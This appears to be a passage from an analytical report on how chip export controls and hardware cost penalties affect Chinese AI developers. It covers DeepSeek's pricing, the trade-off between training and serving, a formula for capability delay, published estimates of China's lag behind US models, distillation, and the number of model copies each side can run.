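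These ratios do not mean that DeepSeek serves tokens at a twentieth of Anthropic's cost. The models differ in size and ability, and a smaller model needs less memory traffic for each token. DeepSeek charges three times as much for V4-Pro as for the smaller V4-Flash. Anthropic's price also includes a profit margin of unknown size, while DeepSeek, which was raising money from investors in August, could afford to sell at a loss for a while. List prices also do not show which chips a developer uses. If a Chinese developer serves its customers from Nvidia chips that it bought earlier or rents abroad, its price cannot be used to estimate the cost of Huawei's.

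DeepSeek's price changes are the best evidence that price and cost can move separately. *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek made a 75% discount on V4 permanent in May, setting off a price war. That implies an earlier V4-Pro price of about $3.48. In August, the price rose to $3.96 at peak times. The cost of running the model cannot have fallen by three-quarters and then more than quadrupled within a few months.

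A rough estimate suggests that the old price was close to cost. If V4-Pro costs twice as much per token as DeepSeek-R1 did on the 910C, and the chips are busy half the time, a million output tokens cost about $0.77 in hardware and electricity. That is slightly less than the old price of $0.87 and about a fifth of the new peak price. Both assumptions are guesses, and if the true cost were twice this estimate, the old price would not have covered it.

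### Serving users or training the next model

A developer that cannot buy more chips must divide the ones it has between training and serving. Suppose it owns 100,000 910Cs and wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of the run in the training example. The remaining chips serve a model like DeepSeek-R1 at the speed Huawei measured. Half of them handle prefill, and the chips are busy half the time. The last column shows how many AI agents the serving chips could run if each agent wrote 20 tokens a second continuously.

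| Chips used for training | Length of the training run | Output tokens per day | Agents running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 226 days | 3.4 trillion | 1.9 million |
| 50,000 | 91 days | 2.1 trillion | 1.2 million |
| 80,000 | 57 days | 0.8 trillion | 0.5 million |

Finishing the model in two months instead of seven and a half means giving up three-quarters of the serving capacity and the revenue that comes with it. Agents make the choice harder because one that runs all day writes about 1.7 million tokens, hundreds of times what a person chatting for a few minutes would need. They also build up long histories, which take up memory and leave room for fewer users. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, lengthening prompts from about 1,000 tokens to about 4,000 cut decode throughput by 29%, even though the answers were shorter.

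DeepSeek's new prices look like a way of rationing scarce chips. The company said it was changing them "to allocate resources more reasonably", and the surcharge applies during Chinese office hours, when demand is presumably highest. In June it planned to charge $1.77 for V4-Pro at peak times, but in August it settled on more than double that. Moving customers to evenings and weekends lets the same chips serve more people, or leaves larger blocks of them free for research during the day.

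Scarcity may not fully explain the price increase, though. The off-peak price also more than doubled. DeepSeek was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to show investors more revenue.

Other companies' behaviour also points to a shortage. According to a Reuters report relayed by 观察者网, ByteDance doubled an order with the chip designer Iluvatar CoreX to 100,000 chips, mainly to serve its Doubao chatbot, and Iluvatar handed over some processors it had meant to use itself.

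Chinese developers also compete with foreign customers, for whom Huawei and its partners built the first 950DT cluster, according to ServerNews.

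## From a cost gap to a capability gap

A developer that pays more for computation can often build the same model as its rivals, but only once better methods have made that model cheaper to train. At the 2026 hardware penalty, a simple formula gives a delay of about 11 months. Chinese models in 2026 were only four to eight months behind American ones on most measures, even though Chinese developers had much smaller budgets as well as worse chips. China is probably much further behind in how many copies of a good model and how many experiments it can run.

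### How long a cost penalty delays a model

Suppose a leading developer spends C to reach some level of ability. A developer in the constrained state has the same budget but pays K times as much for computation, so the same model would cost it K × C. If the cost of reaching a fixed ability falls r-fold a year, the model will cost K × C ÷ r^t after t years. The developer can afford it once that equals C, so:

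Delay in years = ln K ÷ ln r

If r is 4, the 2026 hardware penalty of 3.4 delays the model by 0.9 years. A penalty of 10, which CNAS forecast for 2027, delays it by 1.7 years, and a penalty of 25 by 2.3 years. The formula also works for unequal budgets. A developer with a tenth of the leaders' money that pays 2.5 times as much for computation has the same delay as one with an equal budget and a penalty of 25.

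Each doubling of the penalty adds the same delay, six months when r is 4. The hardware penalty of 3 to 7 forecast for 2030 would therefore mean a delay of 10 to 17 months.

r should include only progress that the lagging state shares. The leaders' costs fall partly because new methods need less computation and partly because their computation gets cheaper. If their total cost falls fourfold a year and their hardware improves by 32%, the remaining factor of three comes from software. A state whose own chips get no cheaper gains only from the software, so its r is 3, and a penalty of 3.4 delays it by 13 months instead of 11. If the leaders also keep secret a third of their software gains (counted in doublings), r falls to about 2.1 and the delay grows to 20 months.

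### How fast better software cuts the cost

Researchers usually estimate software progress by comparing released models. Some pick a level of ability and measure how quickly the computation needed to reach it fell. Others fit a statistical model that relates ability to computation and release date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews both methods and concludes that the computation needed for a given ability falls several-fold a year, but that no exact figure is very reliable. Developers often don't publish how much computation they used, and few benchmarks stay difficult long enough to show a trend.

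Many estimates are close to the value of 4 used above. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three that put the halving time at six to eight months, or a fall of about three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two- to sixfold. Newer estimates vary more. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6 for all models and 9 for those with the best algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a much lower figure, based on training small models with old and new methods.

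*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI-risk non-profit MIRI, examines how quickly an ability gets cheaper after somebody has reached it, which is the question a lagging state faces. The same data gave a 60-fold yearly fall in cost under one averaging method and a 16-fold fall under another. The author expects about a 20-fold fall over the next year.

The table applies these rates to the three penalties. It assumes that the state's own computation gets no cheaper.

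| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation needed | Delay at K = 3.4 | Delay at K = 10 | Delay at K = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, converted by Epoch AI | 2.2-fold | 18 months | 34 months | 48 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 12 months | 22 months | 31 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, all models | 6-fold | 8 months | 15 months | 22 months |
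| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| MIRI's expectation | 20-fold | 5 months | 9 months | 13 months |

Epoch AI's 80% range around its best guess is 2-fold to 50-fold, so uncertainty about r matters at least as much as uncertainty about the hardware penalty.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates of China's lag measure how long ago the best American model was only as good as the best Chinese model is now.

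Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure China's lag each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and finds when the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024.

In early 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI. This is close to a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. But Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. The estimates of four and seven months differ because a jump at the frontier widens the score gap immediately,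 while a backward-looking lag grows only as time passes.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and test questions as exam questions of unknown difficulty, and finds the values that best explain who answered what:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

By this method, V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. According to CAISI, the benchmarks DeepSeek chose made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself put the lag at three to six months. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

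*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks and on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Open models had trailed the frontier by six to ten months through most of 2025.

In July 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. The model beat the best American models in front-end coding tests, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculated the Chinese lag with two indexes and got very different answers. One of the indexes, published by Artificial Analysis, gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems.

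| Measurement | Model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023–2025 | Best Chinese model at each date | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3–6 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
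| scaling01, Epoch AI's index | Kimi K3 | 4.4–5.3 months |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis' index | Kimi K3 | 1.2–1.6 months |

Other observers of Kimi K3 gave estimates closer to scaling01's longer one. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggested three to five months, and thezvi guessed six in *On Kimi K3* and thought four was the minimum.

The lag may have grown since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index in September. That is about 10 points above scaling01's preliminary estimate for Kimi K3, or nine months of progress at the usual rate, though newer Chinese models may have closed some of the gap. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also put the lag at up to nine months.

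News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. These figures are hard to interpret because scores bunch together near the top of a test. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96%, only three points below GPT-5.5's 99%, but made four times as many mistakes.

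A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months behind would manage tasks less than a third as long.

### Models the public cannot use

All these measurements depend on when developers release their models. Anthropic's staff could use its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026. The company announced the model on 7 April but gave only selected partners access. A model of similar ability, Fable 5, reached the public in June. A lag measured from public release would therefore start about three and a half months after Anthropic had the capability.

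Chinese developers also have models they have not yet released, so the correction is only the difference between the two countries' release delays, and scaling01 thinks longer safety testing in the United States could add about a month.

A forward-looking lag is the time China will take to match the best model that exists now. By extending the trend in Chinese scores, scaling01 estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement and more than 12 after Anthropic's staff first had access. This is a forecast, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months from the announcement, but it is much closer to what the formula calculates than the backward-looking lag is.

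### Why the measured lag is so short

The hardware penalty alone would explain a lag of this size if budgets were equal, but they are very unequal. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* reports that Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computation. With a tenfold gap in computation and an r of 4, Chinese models should be 20 months behind.

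**Growing budgets.** The formula assumes that the lagging developer waits with a fixed budget. In reality, the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the lagging developer's computation grows g-fold a year and software cuts the requirement s-fold, then:

Delay in years = ln K ÷ ln (s × g)

Here K is the ratio between the two sides' computation. If K is 10, s is 4 and g is 5, the delay falls from 20 months to 9. If s is 10, as Epoch AI guesses, the delay is 7 months, the same as the measured average. Chinese developers can stay close without outspending American ones if they increase their computation almost as fast. Epoch AI believes that the overall ratio has not changed much.

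Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about as much computation to train V3.2-Exp in September 2025 as to train R1 that January. V3.2-Exp still scored about 5 points higher than R1, a rate of 8 points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. Both scores are uncertain by a few points, but they suggest that a developer with flat computation keeps improving but still falls further behind the frontier.

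Total spending is not higher in China. Stanford University's AI Index puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures exclude government money, which is unlikely to make up a 23-fold difference.

**Foreign chips.** Chinese developers have trained most of their models on Western chips, and Blablová and Rahman expect them to keep preferring them for at least a few more years. If a mix of foreign and domestic chips lowers the average penalty from 3.7 to about 2.5, the delay at equal budgets and an r of 4 falls from 11 months to 8. The evidence that developers use foreign chips is very good, but the effect is modest. It also does not narrow the tenfold gap, which is a gap in spending.

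A developer that has seen a method work elsewhere can skip many failed experiments. OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, probably using about a tenth as much training computation. A small academic team also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months.

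Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. American developers read Chinese papers too, and a copied method still needs a new training run, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more computation for experiments than for final training runs, whereas final runs would use most of it if copying removed most of the need for research. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that MiniMax devotes a larger share to final runs, as expected of a follower, but Zhipu AI does not.

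**Learning from stronger models' answers.** In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. This helps the follower much more than the leader. DeepSeek demonstrated it with its own models by using R1's answers to train smaller models from Alibaba:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition maths (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
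| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens of answers are enough for this. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. McGuire reports in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude. This suggests distillation, but text written by Claude is now common on the internet and could have the same effect.

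Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation needed several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. A fivefold saving would reduce a 25-fold handicap to a 5-fold one and, with an r of 4 and fixed budgets, shorten the delay from 28 months to 14. The high estimates of r may already include some of this saving, because they cover models trained on other models' answers, so adding all of it to those estimates could count some of it twice.

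**Benchmarks that miss costly abilities.** Chinese models do better on well-known public tests than on private tests and long tasks. CAISI's results for V4 Pro show this pattern clearly.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (SMT 2025), public | 99% | 96% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond), public | 96% | 90% |
| Rewriting software in another language (PortBench), private | 78% | 44% |
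| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), partly private | 79% | 46% |

Kimi K3 has a similar weakness. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models averaged 20. In a simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a reason, which would make sense because safeguards on the public versions of American models limit the hacking answers that anyone can collect.

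Growing computation and distillation probably explain most of the mismatch, and foreign chips and published methods explain a smaller part. The weak results on private and difficult tests suggest that some of the mismatch is not real, and that V4 Pro's lag is closer to CAISI's estimate of eight months than to two months.

### Copies, experiments and adoption

Besides the lag in its best model, a country can face gaps in the computation it needs to run copies of its models and to do research, and those gaps can be much larger.

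Suppose the leader has 100 units of computation and the constrained state has 10, after allowing for its worse chips. The leader spends 20 units on training its best model, 50 on experiments and 30 on running models. The state matches the leader's model seven months later. If better software cuts the computation needed to train such a model tenfold a year, the state needs 5.2 units for its training run. It divides the rest between experiments and running models in the same proportions as the leader.

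| Use | Leader | Constrained state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the best model | 20 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Experiments | 50 | 3.0 | 17 |
| Running models | 30 | 1.8 | 17 |

The state stays only seven months behind by devoting half its computation to one model. It can then run a seventeenth as many copies of a model of the same size, and a seventeenth as many experiments. Distillation and published methods would reduce the need for experiments, but they don't provide chips for running copies.

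The number of copies matters more as AI takes over more work. A company that wants 10,000 agents to write software needs enough chips to run them all, however good the model is. Developers that can run fewer copies could also fall further behind in the quality of their best model. Epoch AI points out that developers with more computing power can run more of the best AIs on their own research. In April 2026, it thought this benefit was noticeable but not decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years.

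Adoption depends less on chips. China's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and government, as Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. Chinese models are also cheap and easy to adapt. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open source AI* notes that Chinese models are gaining users even in the United States.

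Open weights help China here because a foreign company can run a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips without using China's computing power. Inside China, each additional user competes for the same scarce accelerators, so heavy use of agents could spread less easily than use of chatbots or small factory models. China could therefore be months behind in its best model, far behind in the number of copies it runs, and ahead in some industries' use of AI.

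### Do chip limits slow Chinese AI?

Some analysts think efficiency gains are making chip limits matter less. Their best example is Kimi K3, from Moonshot, which has about 300 employees. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recounts that Moonshot released the model, which is close to the best American ones, days after SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

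However, Kimi K3 is a poor example of building a model with little compute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its developers had stronger models to learn from. Efficiency gains let a follower reach an old frontier at lower cost, but it can't pass the leader unless it finds better methods before the leader does. Epoch AI sees no reason why developers with less compute should do that more often.

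On a rival view, the same gains help the richer side more. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that some methods work better the more computation a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed 6.3 times less computation than the design it replaced at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If a new method followed the same pattern, a developer with ten times as much computation would get a gain 2.6 times as large.

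That would increase a tenfold advantage to about 26-fold. But the experiments used less than a millionth of the computation used in a modern training run, so the pattern may not hold at today's scale. Both sides also adopted the Transformer long ago. The view is more convincing for research, because a developer with little computation may be unable to test whether a new method works at full scale.

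Others expect chip limits to have a delayed effect. Chips bought before the controls tightened stay useful for years, and Chinese developers could rent chips abroad freely until November 2026. Meanwhile, American spending keeps rising. Anthropic's spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said the gap with the United States may be widening. A commenter on *On Kimi K3* also expects the next class of very large models to need bigger linked systems or newer memory, and China is short of both.

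Suppose the leaders' computation grows fivefold a year, software improves fourfold, and China's computation stops growing. By the formula, Chinese models would then advance less than half as fast as the frontier, and a lag of 9 months would grow to almost 16 within a year. If China's computation still doubled each year, the lag would grow to about 13 months. The lag could grow further if slower growth in computation also slowed China's software research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes this effect for the leaders, but a follower can copy part of what it fails to discover.

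Sceptics can answer that the first broad controls are four years old and the lag has not clearly grown. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) took Kimi K3 as a sign of the controls' limits. But if Epoch AI is right that the ratio of computation has barely changed, the past four years are little guide to how a change in that ratio would affect the lag. The new rule on renting and the halt in Nvidia's shipments make 2027 a better test.

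The last position is that chip controls speed up self-sufficiency. Meituan's training run without Nvidia hardware and CXMT's decision to make advanced memory despite poor yields fit this view. Without the controls, Huawei would have had fewer customers willing to work through its software problems.

It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, since China was already subsidising its chip industry. Self-sufficiency is also expensive in the meantime. Training on Ascend 910Cs at a penalty of 3.7, instead of H200s at 1.5, adds about eight months at an r of 4 and a fixed budget. Domestic production is under 5% of Nvidia's, measured in computing capacity, and would have to grow much faster than Nvidia's for years before it could replace the foreign chips that Chinese developers have relied on.
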